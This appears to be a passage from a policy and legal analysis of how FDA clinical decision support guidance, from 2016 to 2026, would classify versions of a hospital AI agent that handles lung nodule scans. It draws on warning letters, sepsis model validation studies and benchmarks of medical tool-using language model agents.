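The guidance illustrates the policy with pairs of similar products. In a webinar for industry, Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explained which criterion each rejected product fails. Some of the pairs are:

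| Software the FDA would leave alone | Changed version that stays under oversight | Criterion the change fails |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future heart and circulation problems from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours | 4 |
| The same risk score | Also uses genetic variants with no established relevance | 1 and 2 |
| Drafts a summary of a radiologist's findings, with a specific diagnosis for a professional to review | Analyses the image itself to produce the findings | 1 |
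| The same draft summary | Uses information that nobody can verify as coming from accepted sources | 2 |
| Assigns a patient with chronic low back pain to one course of care | Does so for acute back pain after an injury | 4 |

The radiology pair is the closest to the hospital agent. Software may propose a specific diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings without FDA enforcement, but not if it also measures something in the image. The method tests therefore also determine whether software qualifies for the enforcement policy. If a maker moves the image analysis into a separate detector, an agent that lists options can fall outside the device definition, and one that names a single option may avoid enforcement.

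The heart risk pair shows that a prediction's time frame matters, but not where the cut-off is. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary by two lawyers (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), points out that the FDA does not specify which prediction periods need review. The agency would not review a program that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant, so the cut-off appears to be between one day and 90. But a prediction's time frame is only a rough guide to its urgency. The hospital calculator gives the chance that a nodule is cancer, with no time frame, and the proposed response is a scan in three months.

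Faruq and Deoras describe the long-term heart risk score as failing criterion 3, so it is a device, though the FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for it. By the same reasoning, a program that displayed only the 8% chance of cancer would be a device, while a program that listed four possible procedures in order of preference would meet criterion 3. This difference is strange, because a list of procedures that includes a biopsy surely has at least as much influence as a percentage. Criterion 4 also encourages the maker of version B to show the 8%, because it is part of the basis for the list. The legal positions differ, although the result for patients may be the same if the FDA enforces nothing in either case.

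Gonzalez and Newberger wonder why the FDA did not interpret criterion 3 more generously, and note that enforcement discretion lets the agency change its mind. To regulate a product that meets all four criteria, and so is not a device, the FDA would have to change its interpretation or use a special procedure. A product under enforcement discretion is already a device, so its maker depends on the FDA continuing not to enforce the requirements.

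### What the doctor would have to review

Criterion 4 is harder to apply to an agent that calls several tools. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs, describe in plain language how the maker developed and validated the algorithm, and give the health care professional relevant facts about the patient, including which data are missing or corrupted. The professional should also be able to see how the software's logic applied to that patient.

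Software can fail this criterion even if it only lists options and the decision isn't urgent. In one of the FDA's examples, a program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and states who should use it and for which patients. The FDA still considers it a device function because the doctor cannot tell what information the program took from the medical record, what mattered most to the result, or whether the maker tested it on data separate from the training data.

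The basis for the hospital agent's recommendation is spread across several programs. The doctor would need to know which detector and calculator the agent used, what values it passed between them and why it chose that calculator. A log of the agent's calls can show most of this. A doctor who doubts the 8% can enter the same values into the published formula and see whether the result matches.

The log would not show every error, though. If the detector missed a second nodule, the doctor would have to look at the scan or read the radiologist's report to find it. It may also be hard to tell why a language model chose one calculator over another. The model can write a plausible explanation, but the FDA has not said whether that counts as part of the "basis" that a professional must be able to review. And if hospitals connect their own tools, the agent's maker cannot describe how other companies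 validated them.

Showing everything would not solve this either, because the FDA advises makers to avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. Gonzalez and Newberger read the 2026 wording as asking for less detail than before, which they welcome for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms. But an agent that shortens its own log has to choose what to leave out, and a wrong choice could hide an error the doctor should have caught.

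### Forwarding data

Version A, which only forwards the detector's result, may not need to meet the four criteria. The U.S. Code separately excludes software for transferring, storing, converting or displaying device data and results, unless the maker intends it to interpret or analyse them. FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies Resulting from Section 3060* (2019) applies this exclusion to medical images too, even when the data is for immediate clinical action. Criterion 1's restriction on images therefore does not apply to a program that only delivers them.

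An agent can easily lose this exclusion. The FDA counts alarms, alerts, flags and the ranking of patients by their condition as analysis. Version A would only be transferring data if it forwarded every result in order of arrival, but if it put the patient with the largest nodule at the top of the doctor's list, it would be analysing data and would have to qualify under the four criteria instead. To fit the FDA's description of excluded software, it must also neither modify the data nor control or alter the settings of a connected device. An agent that adjusted the detector's sensitivity before each scan would not fit that description, and it is debatable whether one that only starts the detector would.

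Another problem with Version A is that it runs the risk calculator, as the other versions do, even though it doesn't pass on the score. FDA's *Medical Device Data Systems, Medical Image Storage Devices* (2022) limits the category to software "solely intended" to transfer, store, convert or display data. Sending the nodule's features to a calculator is hard to describe in those terms, even if nobody sees the score. A maker who wanted to avoid this doubt would remove the calculator.

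### Products with several functions

Device law treats each function of a product separately, and FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product. Software that stores, transfers and analyses data therefore has three functions. The hospital agent could similarly have one function that moves the scan, another that recommends a next step and, in version D, a third that places the order. The word "acquire" would then be less of a problem, because fetching the scan could fall under the transfer exclusion and the four criteria would apply only to the recommendation. The FDA might object that the only purpose of fetching the scan is to produce the recommendation, which would make the two a single function.

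If one company sells the agent and the detector together, the FDA can consider, when it reviews the detector, whether the agent's effect on it could increase risk or impair performance. An agent that sometimes sends the detector another patient's scan would clearly matter. The FDA would find it harder to address an agent that enters the detector's correct result into the wrong calculator, because that mistake comes after the detector has finished and does not make the detector work worse.

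The policy concerns products, so the FDA has less opportunity to apply it when different companies sell the agent and the detector. The agency may then review the detector before the agent exists. The FDA also does not intend to review a function under enforcement discretion merely because its product contains another device function. A single-recommendation agent could therefore remain under enforcement discretion even if its maker sold it with a regulated detector.

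### Who receives the advice

Criterion 3 limits the exclusion to software that advises health care professionals. These include nurses, pharmacists, physical therapists and technologists as well as doctors. Software that gives medical recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. If the hospital put version B's list directly into the patient's online account, and the software's maker had designed it for that use, the exclusion would no longer apply. Some patient software may still benefit from the FDA's other enforcement policies for low-risk products.

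The identity of the recipient is easy to check, but it is a crude measure of influence, since an experienced patient may question a suggestion that a busy doctor accepts. If one agent sends its recommendation to another agent, the immediate recipient is not a health care professional, so on a literal reading the first agent fails criterion 3. Its maker could answer that the second agent only passes the recommendation to a doctor, but that answer would not work if the second agent acted on the recommendation itself.

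### The four versions, criterion by criterion

The table applies when the agent fetches the scan, the detector returns text, and any reader is a doctor with time to think. "Clear" means the statute or the FDA's guidance gives a fairly direct answer, and "arguable" means a competent lawyer could defend either result.

| | A: forwards the result | B: lists options | C: names one step | D: places the order |
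|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Criterion 1** (images) | Arguable: depends on "acquire" | Arguable, same reason | Arguable, same reason | Arguable, same reason |
| **Criterion 2** (medical information) | Arguable: depends on the detector's labelling | Arguable, same reason | Arguable, same reason | Arguable, same reason |
| **Criterion 3** (supports judgement) | Arguable: gives no recommendation | Clear: meets it | Clear under the guidance: fails. Arguable under the statute alone | Clear: fails |
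| **Criterion 4** (independent review) | Arguable: little to review | Arguable: depends on what the doctor can see | Arguable, same reason | Clear: fails |
| **Another way out** | Transfer exclusion: clear if the maker removes the calculator | None obvious | Enforcement discretion: arguable | Administrative exclusion: weak |
| **Likely status** | Not a device | Not a device, if it explains itself well | A device, perhaps without enforcement | Probably a device |

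Even if versions A and B qualify for an exclusion, the U.S. Code lets the government withdraw it when use of a function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The government must first publish a proposed order with its evidence and allow at least 30 days for comments. It has to consider how likely and severe the harm would be if the software failed, how far the maker intends it to support professional judgement, whether a professional has a reasonable opportunity to review the basis for its output, and who will use it and where. All of these factors concern influence or what is at stake, and none concerns whether the software analyses images. But the government has to act against identified functions, so this power is a remedy for known dangers and makers can't apply it as a general test before release.

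The answer for version C depends on whether a repeat CT in three months is the only clinically appropriate option. The hospital could argue that it is, because under the screening protocol described earlier, a score of 6% or more leads to that scan. But version B gives the doctor four options for the same patient, and if all four are reasonable, the repeat CT is not the only appropriate one. The FDA's examples are less strict than its stated condition. In one of them, software recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotic use, even though doctors can often choose between several antibiotics in such cases.

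C's maker could avoid the issue by giving the doctor a ranked list with the repeat CT at the top. The FDA accepts ranked lists under criterion 3, and many doctors might take the first option. The maker could also challenge the FDA's interpretation, because the statute protects software that supports professionals or provides "recommendations" and does not require more than one recommendation for each patient. A court might decide that a single suggestion, with its reasons, is a recommendation in the ordinary sense, or it might equally accept the FDA's view that a single specific answer directs the doctor.

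Version D fails the influence criteria most clearly. It orders the scan without recommending it to anyone or giving a doctor a chance to review its reasons first. It doesn't qualify for enforcement discretion either, because that requires software to meet every criterion except the third. Giving a doctor time to cancel the order might help under criterion 4, but the agent would still be making the decision unless someone intervened.

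Version D seems to meet the general definition of a device because it decides that a patient with a suspicious nodule needs the scan, and that decision is part of diagnosing disease. D's maker could still argue that the agent is not a device, since the administrative exclusion covers appointment schedules and laboratory workflow, and every hospital has software that transmits orders. That argument would be reasonable for a program that books a scan after a doctor has chosen it, but it is much weaker for D.

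Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, however, reports that some legal experts have raised concerns about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. None of the examples in the FDA's CDS guidance describes software that chooses its own tools and then places a medical order, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) was still asking the public how to assess the risks of generative AI devices. The maker of version D would therefore have to make its case to the agency without a published example.

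## How the FDA has drawn and enforced the line since 2016

The four criteria have not changed since the 21st Century Cures Act became law on 13 December 2016, but the FDA's interpretation of them has. The agency published drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final guidance in 2022 and two revisions in January 2026. Software that names a single next step, as version C of the hospital agent does, could have gained or lost device status several times in those years even if its code stayed the same.

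### Where the exclusion came from

The exclusion began as an industry proposal. *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2023) traces it to the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, a group formed in 2012 after an FDA workshop on the subject. The Coalition wanted the agency not to regulate software that was "suitably transparent", meaning that doctors could see how it reached a recommendation. The Coalition argued that if doctors can reach their own conclusions without relying on the software, any mistake is part of the practice of medicine, which state medical boards oversee. The FDA declined the proposal, so the Coalition took it to Congress.

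Criterion 4 is largely that idea in statutory form, which helps explain why it fits agents badly. It assumes that a doctor reaches their own conclusion before the software's output affects the patient, but version D has no doctor in that role.

### The drafts of 2017 and 2019

The first draft, FDA's *Clinical and Patient Decision Support Software* (2017), set strict requirements for explanation but placed few limits on how directly software could advise. To fall outside the device definition, software had to let its users "reach the same recommendation" on their own from publicly available sources. A program that used an undisclosed algorithm to pick a class of blood pressure drug was therefore a device.

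But the advice could be very specific if its basis was public. One of the agency's examples of non-device software suggested raising the oxygen setting by 0.1 for a ventilated patient with acute respiratory distress syndrome when blood oxygen was within a certain range. Under today's guidance, that single instruction would very likely fail both influence criteria. Version C would have had a reasonable case for counting as non-device software in 2017, since a doctor could look up the risk formula and the screening protocol and reach the same recommendation for a repeat CT.

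In 2019 the FDA dropped the demand for public sources and let developers supply the supporting information themselves. It also brought in a grid from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators that includes the FDA. The grid rates software from I (lowest) to IV (highest) by its role in a decision and the seriousness of the patient's condition:

| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives the next step | Software informs |
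|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Non-serious | II | I | I |

A condition counts as serious if, for example, an accurate diagnosis is vital to avoid an unnecessary biopsy, so a suspicious lung nodule is at least serious. Version B, which lists options, would be in category I, and version C would be in category II if its suggestion guides the next test. Version D would be in category II or III, depending on whether ordering a scan counts as diagnosing. The grid sorts the versions by influence and also by the stakes, which a test of influence alone leaves out.

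The FDA still used the four criteria to determine what was a device, and used the grid only to decide which devices to leave alone. If software only informed doctors about a non-serious condition, the agency did not intend to enforce device requirements, even when the doctors could not see the basis for the advice. One example was a program that chose a class of over-the-counter allergy drug by an undisclosed method. The agency also did not intend to enforce the requirements for patient software if the condition was non-serious and the patient could review the basis for the advice. The 2017 draft had not limited this policy for patient software to non-serious conditions.

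The draft was also unclear about software like version C, because software that recommends a repeat CT in three months could be classed as either a device or a non-device. The FDA listed programs that recommend a diagnostic test in line with practice guidelines as examples of non-devices. But it also wrote that functions doctors rely on to guide the next diagnostic step go beyond recommending, and so are devices.

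### The narrower reading of 2022

The final guidance of September 2022 departed from the draft. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022), a law firm's alert to clients, found it surprising that the agency had not issued such large changes as a new draft for comment. The FDA removed the grid and the policy of leniency towards low-risk devices, without stating whether it still followed that policy.

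Most of the new limits in the 2022 guidance concerned influence. Software now failed criterion 3 if it supported time-critical decisions, gave a risk score for a particular disease, or gave "a single, specific, selected output or solution" (the guidance's wording, as quoted by Gonzalez and Newberger) instead of a list of options. In 2019 the FDA had given the example of a machine-learning program that identifies hospital patients with type 1 diabetes who are at increased risk of heart problems after surgery. That program was not a device if its logic and inputs were explained. Under the 2022 wording, explaining them no longer exempted the program, because its output was a risk for a specific condition.

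In 2022 the FDA also narrowed its tests of method. It began to consider how often a measurement is taken when deciding whether it is medical information or a pattern, a factor it had not mentioned before. In 2019 it had listed device outputs such as heart rate and blood pressure as medical information, but in 2022 it added that device results should come from uses consistent with the device's FDA-required labelling. That condition makes it risky for the hospital agent to use a detector meant for radiologists, and it comes from the agency's reading of the statute only since 2022.

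Some developers welcomed the guidance. According to the trade publication MedTech Dive, they included Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software, and the Mayo Clinic, which was developing algorithms to detect heart conditions from ECG data. Both were working on products that would need FDA review on most readings of the statute. A developer in that position loses little from a strict rule and may gain if its competitors have to follow it too.

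### Did the FDA add conditions that Congress had not?

Other developers thought the agency had gone beyond the law. On 6 February 2023 the CDS Coalition petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. It wanted the agency to accept that excluded software can recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and that urgency does not automatically make software a device. The Coalition's lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, told Al-Faruque: "We don't just disagree philosophically with the agency, we think they're legally wrong." He also described the petition as legal cover, because a company that followed its own reading of the statute could point to the petition as evidence of good faith.

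Senator Bill Cassidy of Louisiana made a similar complaint in April 2024. He argued that the guidance departed unacceptably from the terms of the Cures Act, according to *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support*, an article by Medmarc, which insures medical technology companies.

The FDA replied in December 2024 with answers to common questions, which Medmarc's *FDA Stands Its Ground on CDS Guidance* summarises. The agency kept its position on single recommendations and its limit on urgent uses, although software that only retrieves information such as laboratory results and medical history could still support urgent decisions. It also said it would not enforce device requirements for simple calculations that clinicians routinely use and could do by hand, which might protect the hospital's risk calculator.

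The FDA has a stronger case for limiting urgent uses than for requiring software to offer at least two options. Criterion 4 requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and review takes time, so a limit on urgent uses follows fairly naturally. The two-option minimum has no comparable support. Whether a single answer directs doctors instead of supporting them is a question about doctors' behavior that the wording of the statute cannot settle.

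Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed a second petition, according to McCarty (2023) in *FDA's guidance for clinical decision support draws second request for withdrawal*. As Medmarc describes it, she argued that the guidance violates the First Amendment by restricting the information that doctors, and through them their patients, can get. This argument goes further than the Coalition's. If a court accepted it in full, the court might also have to question the statute, because Congress itself left some software recommendations subject to FDA review. The FDA had answered neither petition when Medmarc wrote, more than a year after both were filed.

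Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA when it issued the 2017 draft, objected to a different effect of the guidance. He thinks building a tool into a hospital's medical record system should not by itself make the tool a device. The four criteria do not mention integration, so formally the FDA could agree with him. But in practice, unlike a stand-alone program into which a doctor types a few values, a tool inside the record can read hourly vital signs, which the agency treats as a pattern, and can interrupt the doctor with an alert. Integration matters because of what it lets the software read and do, and a hospital agent is useful mainly because of that access.

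### January 2026

The FDA replaced the guidance on 6 January 2026, again without asking for comments first. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The main change was the new enforcement discretion for software that recommends a single option when only one is appropriate. The FDA also removed the statement that risk scores fail criterion 3 and listed several risk scores among the products it would leave alone.

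The Coalition thus got much of the practical result it had asked for on single answers, but the FDA did not concede the legal point. The Coalition got very little on urgency. The FDA moved its discussion of automation bias from criterion 3 to criterion 4, where it has a firmer basis in the statute's text, but software for urgent decisions still did not meet the criteria.

On 29 January the FDA reissued the document to delete leftover references to time-critical decisions, which it described as a minor correction. But it missed several examples at the end, where urgency is still part of the reason that software fails "Criterion 3 or 4". This makes no difference to makers, but it suggests that the agency's own account of the two criteria is still unsettled.

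Lawyers disagreed about the size of the change. Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) called that month's activity a significant shift, and noted that on 7 January the FDA had also withdrawn its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) argued that the revision was not a fundamental deregulatory shift, because the agency had kept many of its policies. Both can be right, since the legal category of device is about as wide as before, but the FDA has promised not to enforce the law in one busy part of it.

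The main worry about the looser policy was safety. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency had often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still asked whether it had put innovation ahead of patients. Risk scores and likely diagnoses can harm people if nobody has properly validated them. Goodman and Morgan concluded that the looser policy makes research on the safety of these tools more necessary. Researchers need to know which tools hospitals use and what goes wrong with them, but a maker whom the FDA has promised to leave alone has little reason to list its products or report adverse events. The policy therefore removes some of the data that researchers would use.

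### Which products moved

The table compares how the FDA's guidance has treated six kinds of software over the years. The entries for 2022 and a few others apply the general wording of the guidance to an example from another year.

| Software | 2017 | 2019 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates blood flow to the heart muscle from a CT scan | Device | Device | Device | Device |
| Tells a doctor whether test results meet the definition of diabetes, and explains why | Not a device | Not a device | Device | Device, but not enforced if it is the only appropriate answer |
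| Predicts heart problems after surgery, and explains how | No close example | Not a device | Device | Device; enforcement depends partly on how soon the problems would occur |
| Picks a class of allergy drug for a doctor without explaining why | Device | Device, not enforced | Device, enforcement unclear | Device |
| Helps a patient choose a cold medicine | Device, not enforced | Device, not enforced | Device, enforcement unclear | Device; other policies may apply |
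| Raises an alarm about a stroke | Device, going by a similar example | Device | Device | Device |

The FDA never changed its classification of the image analyser, and it repeated that example and several others about scans almost word for word from 2017 to 2026. Most of the changes it did make were in how it interpreted the influence criteria or in how much it was willing to leave unenforced. This supports the prediction that method tests are easier to apply and cause fewer disputes.

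The support is limited, though, because the method tests caused trouble wherever their wording was vague. In 2022 the FDA described medical information as the type that clinicians normally communicate to each other. Developers could not tell what that included, and the agency had to qualify the phrase in 2026. The term "medical image" has been stable at least partly because it is precise, and an influence test could use equally precise terms.

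The FDA also changed which shortcomings it overlooks. In 2019 it was willing to overlook a missing explanation if the patient's condition was minor. Since 2026 it has overlooked it when a program gives only one answer, even for a grave condition, as long as the doctor has an explanation and enough time. The allergy program has therefore lost its published protection. One of the FDA's examples of a program that now has some protection estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant, a far more serious subject.

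The FDA treated the stroke alarm as a device throughout, but its reasons changed. In 2019 it wrote that such software analyses a medical signal and aids in treatment. By 2026 the example also covered sepsis and described software that analyses "patient-specific medical information", which satisfies both method tests. The software is still a device because it gives a specific output and supports urgent decisions. An agent that monitored laboratory results and nurses' notes for signs of a stroke might have fallen outside the 2019 reasoning because it analysed no medical signal, but that would not exempt it under the 2026 reasoning.

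### The WHOOP letter and its reversal

A warning letter applies the law to a named company, whereas guidance only describes how the FDA intends to apply it, so a letter is better, though imperfect, evidence of the arguments the agency will defend. In July 2025 the FDA sent one to WHOOP, which sells a wristband that estimates blood pressure. WHOOP regarded it as a wellness product, and the same 2016 law excluded software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the device definition. The FDA held that estimating blood pressure is "inherently associated with the diagnosis of hypo- and hypertension", and that the product was therefore a device whatever WHOOP said about its purpose.

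This reasoning works much like a method test. It depends mainly on the quantity the product computes, and less on the maker's claims or what users do with the number. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the agency's position was weak because it had made up the concept of an inherent association.

About six months later the FDA largely abandoned the argument and shifted its focus from what the wristband measures to what its maker intends the measurement to influence. Under its revised wellness guidance of 6 January 2026, a product that estimates blood pressure from outside the body can count as a wellness product if it is solely for wellness uses. Among other conditions, it must not stand in for an FDA-authorised device or "prompt or guide specific clinical action", and it must not show values that mimic clinical ones unless the maker has validated them.

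Under the new test, the wristband may tell users that seeing a health professional could be helpful, but not that a reading is abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect this to confuse people. They also found the guidance inconsistent about whether a product may use clinical ranges. A rule meant to limit a product's influence can also limit the explanation that criterion 4 requires.

The wristband's status would be more complicated still if a hospital agent collected a patient's readings for a month and suggested a change of medication. The wristband's maker could still say that it intended only wellness uses, but the agent's maker could not. The agent would probably also fail criterion 1 because it would be interpreting repeated measurements, so the FDA's method test would cover it even though another company's product did all the measuring.

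### Abiomed and software that relays data

A case from September 2023 comes closer to version A. The FDA sent a warning letter to Abiomed, which makes the Impella heart pump. Among other things, the FDA objected that the company was selling Impella Connect, software that lets hospital staff see the pump controller's screen when they are away from the bedside, without the agency's approval.

Relaying data, which is much of what such software does, would by itself fall under the transfer exclusion. But the patient depends on the pump, and the screen includes alarms, which the FDA does not treat as mere display and which may call for action within minutes. Software that transfers data is not excluded if the transfer is meant to make somebody act quickly.

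Version A is less likely to face FDA oversight because it forwards a finding about a nodule that nobody needs to act on within the hour. An agent that forwarded results from an intensive care monitor and decided which of them should wake a doctor would have a much weaker case for avoiding oversight, even if it did not analyse the waveform.

### Sepsis predictors, reviewed and unreviewed

The FDA chose to pursue the products in the WHOOP and Abiomed letters, but sepsis software shows how uneven such choices can be. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can kill within hours, so hospitals want early warning of it. Like the stroke alarm, sepsis alerts are devices under the current guidance because they influence urgent decisions.

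Some makers have gone through review. In April 2024 the FDA authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, which combines blood markers with other patient data to estimate the risk that a patient has sepsis or will develop it within a day. Epic, the largest American supplier of hospital record systems, had by then offered a sepsis model in its software for years, and hundreds of hospitals had used it without FDA review.

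Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They applied it to 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers chose, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, about two thirds. Of the flagged patients, 12% had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight to find one case.

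These results came from one hospital system, and a different threshold would have given a different balance of misses and false alarms. But later work had similar results. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), by another Michigan team, counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and the model scored 0.62. When the team also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on a suspicion, the model did about as well as guessing. Its predictions seem to have relied on the doctors' own suspicions, recorded as orders for tests and treatment.

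Epic has since revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data. This may well improve its accuracy, but it also complicates the legal position, because the hospital now shapes the software that produces the alerts, just as a hospital that connects its own tools to an agent does.

This evidence does not prove that FDA review would have produced a better model. The studies did not compare the two products on the same patients, and authorisation does not guarantee good performance in every hospital. But a reviewer would have asked for evidence of accuracy before the model reached patients, whereas outside researchers supplied it years afterwards. The influence criteria identified the right kind of product but did not lead to oversight of this one, and no public enforcement action against Epic over the model is known.

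### Language models, agents and the meaning of silence

There is also no known public case in which the FDA has acted against a language model or an agent because of its clinical advice. This absence does not show that the agency regards such systems as safe or as outside its authority.

The FDA may take no action because of its own policy. When it announces enforcement discretion for certain devices, it promises not to act against them, so its inaction doesn't show whether the law covers them. In other cases, the maker's stated purpose makes enforcement harder. A company that sells a general assistant and tells users not to rely on it for medical advice is a harder case than one that sells a lung cancer adviser, even if doctors ask both products the same questions. The FDA can also raise concerns with a company privately, and it has limited staff to look for products that nobody has complained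 about.

Whether the FDA treats a product as a medical device may also depend on whether its maker asks. Gonzalez and Newberger write that large companies such as Apple, Garmin and Google long sold watches with heart rate features that the FDA did not regulate, while smaller, more cautious companies asked the agency about similar products and learned that theirs were devices. If this pattern is typical, the FDA's rulings disproportionately cover products from companies cautious enough to ask.

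Warning letters are good evidence of the FDA's arguments. The WHOOP letter shows that in 2025 the agency was prepared to classify a product by what it measures, and the revised guidance shows that it soon preferred to look at claims and uses. But letters cannot show how often software escapes oversight. There is no public count of the products that meet the device definition, or of how many of them the FDA has examined. Without those counts, we cannot tell whether three letters are a strong enforcement record or a weak one.

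Errors by agents are likely to be especially hard to count. If version D ordered a scan for the wrong patient, the hospital might record a mistaken order or blame the nodule detector, the only part of the system registered with the FDA.

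## Tests and incidents that show where an agent's errors arise

If version D orders a scan for the wrong patient and the hospital blames the nodule detector, the hospital is assuming that the agent only passes along what its tools produce. If that were true, overseeing the tools would be enough, and it would matter little whether the agent counted as a device. It would also mean that researchers could change the language model while keeping the tools fixed, and the results should stay the same. Giving the agent tools that never make mistakes should eliminate its errors. Researchers can test the assumption by checking either prediction.

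### The same tools with different models

Medical calculations are a good first example because a formula gives the same answer whoever enters the numbers. In *Large language model agents can use tools to perform clinical calculations*, Goodell and colleagues (2025) first tested ChatGPT unaided on 48 kinds of medical calculation, and it got about a third of the trials wrong. Over 10,000 trials, they then compared the effects of letting agents look up reference documents, write and run code, or call calculators built for each task. The calculators helped most, cutting errors from 88% to 16% for agents based on LLaMA, Meta's family of open models, and from 64% to 4.8% for agents based on OpenAI's GPT models.

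Most of that improvement came from the tools, which is a good reason to oversee them. But the LLaMA agents still made more than three times as many errors as the other group, which had the same calculators. If the calculators were correct, the models caused the remaining errors by picking the wrong calculator, entering the wrong values or misreporting the result.

The gap was wider in the oncology study by Ferber and colleagues, where a GPT-4 agent successfully made 87.5% of the required tool calls (56 of 64). With the same tools, Llama-3 completed 39.1% and Mixtral, another open model, completed 7.8%. Llama-3 often chose the right tool but gave it missing or wrong inputs. It also made 62 unnecessary calls that failed, some of them for tumours in places it had invented. A regulator who tested only the tools would not have found these errors.

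Even the GPT-4 agent made mistakes that its record of tool calls would not reveal. Every required tool it called ran successfully, but four experts who judged its answers paragraph by paragraph found 223 of 245 paragraphs correct, 16 wrong but harmless, and 6 harmful. *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of agents in simulated online consultations, warns that a tool call can run without an error and still be clinically wrong.

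The agent nevertheless covered 87.2% of the points that experts expected in the treatment plans, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone. It could also search about 6,800 medical documents, so the study does not show how much of the gain came from the specialised tools.

### When every tool is right

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the second kind of test in *DeepTumorVQA*. They asked four agents multiple-choice questions about abdominal CT scans and gave them tools whose measurements came from experts' outlines of the organs and tumours, so the tools were as accurate as the researchers could make them. The agents answered between 46.0% and 63.8% of the questions correctly.

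The questions were hard. Two radiologists working without the tools scored 45.0% and 54.5% on a sample of them. The agent scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an agent is fit for hospital use, but they show that many errors remain when the tools give correct results.

Some agents got stuck on 17–18% of questions, repeating actions until they ran out of steps. They also rarely looked up medical criteria, even when a question depended on them. Training one small medical model, Meissa, on 20,000 worked examples of tool use almost stopped it from getting stuck and raised its score from 46.0% to 63.8%. When the perfect measurements were replaced with those from a real program that outlines organs automatically, the trained agent lost only 2.9 points. For this model, learning to use the tools affected the score about six times as much as having perfect tools.

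That ratio would not hold everywhere. Random errors of about 10% in the measurements cut another model's score from 48.5% to 38.3%, so a bad tool can hurt performance a lot. The same model scored 54.4% when the researchers gave it the measurements as text, without the scan, which suggests that some of its errors came from fetching the measurements. Untrained Meissa did worse when given the text instead, however, so fetching isn't always the problem.

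Orchestration is not neutral by either test. A method test that covers only image analysis would miss the errors described here, but lawmakers could write one that covers software for choosing medical tools or combining their results. These errors therefore do not settle which kind of scope definition is better.

### Choosing the calculator and finding the numbers

The hospital agent has to choose a risk calculator and fill it in from the patient's record. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested these steps separately. It gave 23 models 118 vaguely worded clinical tasks, a database of patient records, web search and a way to run Python code. The best model was Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since surpassed. The model chose 66.7% of the right calculators and found 71.1% of the necessary data, but only 33.9% of its final results were correct. It answered every task, so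 a doctor could not have spotted the errors by looking for missing results.

Many models did not use the tools they had. GPT-5 ran code an average of 0.06 times per task, while Opus 4.5 ran it 3.93 times. This is a problem for a method test, because the maker of the hospital agent might truthfully say it was designed to leave risk calculation to a separate program. If its language model skips that program for one patient and produces the 8% itself, the agent has done the analysis, and a classification based on its design would be wrong for that patient.

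Checking only the final number can also miss errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) criticises an earlier benchmark that accepted any answer within 5% of the correct one, because a model can get that close even after using the wrong formula or misreading the patient's data. The same mistake may produce a badly wrong answer for another patient.

An agent can also write its own tools. *AgentMD* describes one that built 2,164 calculators from published medical papers and then chose among them. It reached 87.7% accuracy in predicting risks, compared with 40.9% for GPT-4 alone. Quality checks found the calculators just over 85% accurate, so some 300 could be faulty. Overseeing the tools would not be a simple alternative to overseeing this agent, because the agent made them.

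### How the errors combine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the nodule detector is right for 95% of patients, that the correct risk calculator is also right for 95%, and that the agent picks the correct calculator 90% of the time. If the errors are independent and every step has to succeed, the probability that the whole chain is right is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81

So the chain is right for about 81% of patients, a figure that appears in neither tool's clearance. Among 1,000 patients it would fail about 188 times. In 100 of those cases the agent would have picked the wrong calculator, so even perfect tools would raise the figure only to 90%.

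The result does not depend heavily on the assumption of independence. With these three error rates, the chain is right for between 80% and 90% of patients. The figure is 80% if no two errors affect the same patient, and 90% if the tools fail only for patients whose calculator was also wrong.

The other assumptions matter more. Not every error changes the outcome. For example, a true risk of 9% reported as 8% still leads to a repeat CT under the screening protocol. But a tool's 95% accuracy applies to patients like those in its validation study. In the Vanderbilt research described earlier, one risk model was useful in one group of patients and little better than guessing in another. An agent that sends a tool the wrong patients can therefore lower the tool's accuracy and also add errors of its own.

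### Tracing a failure to its source

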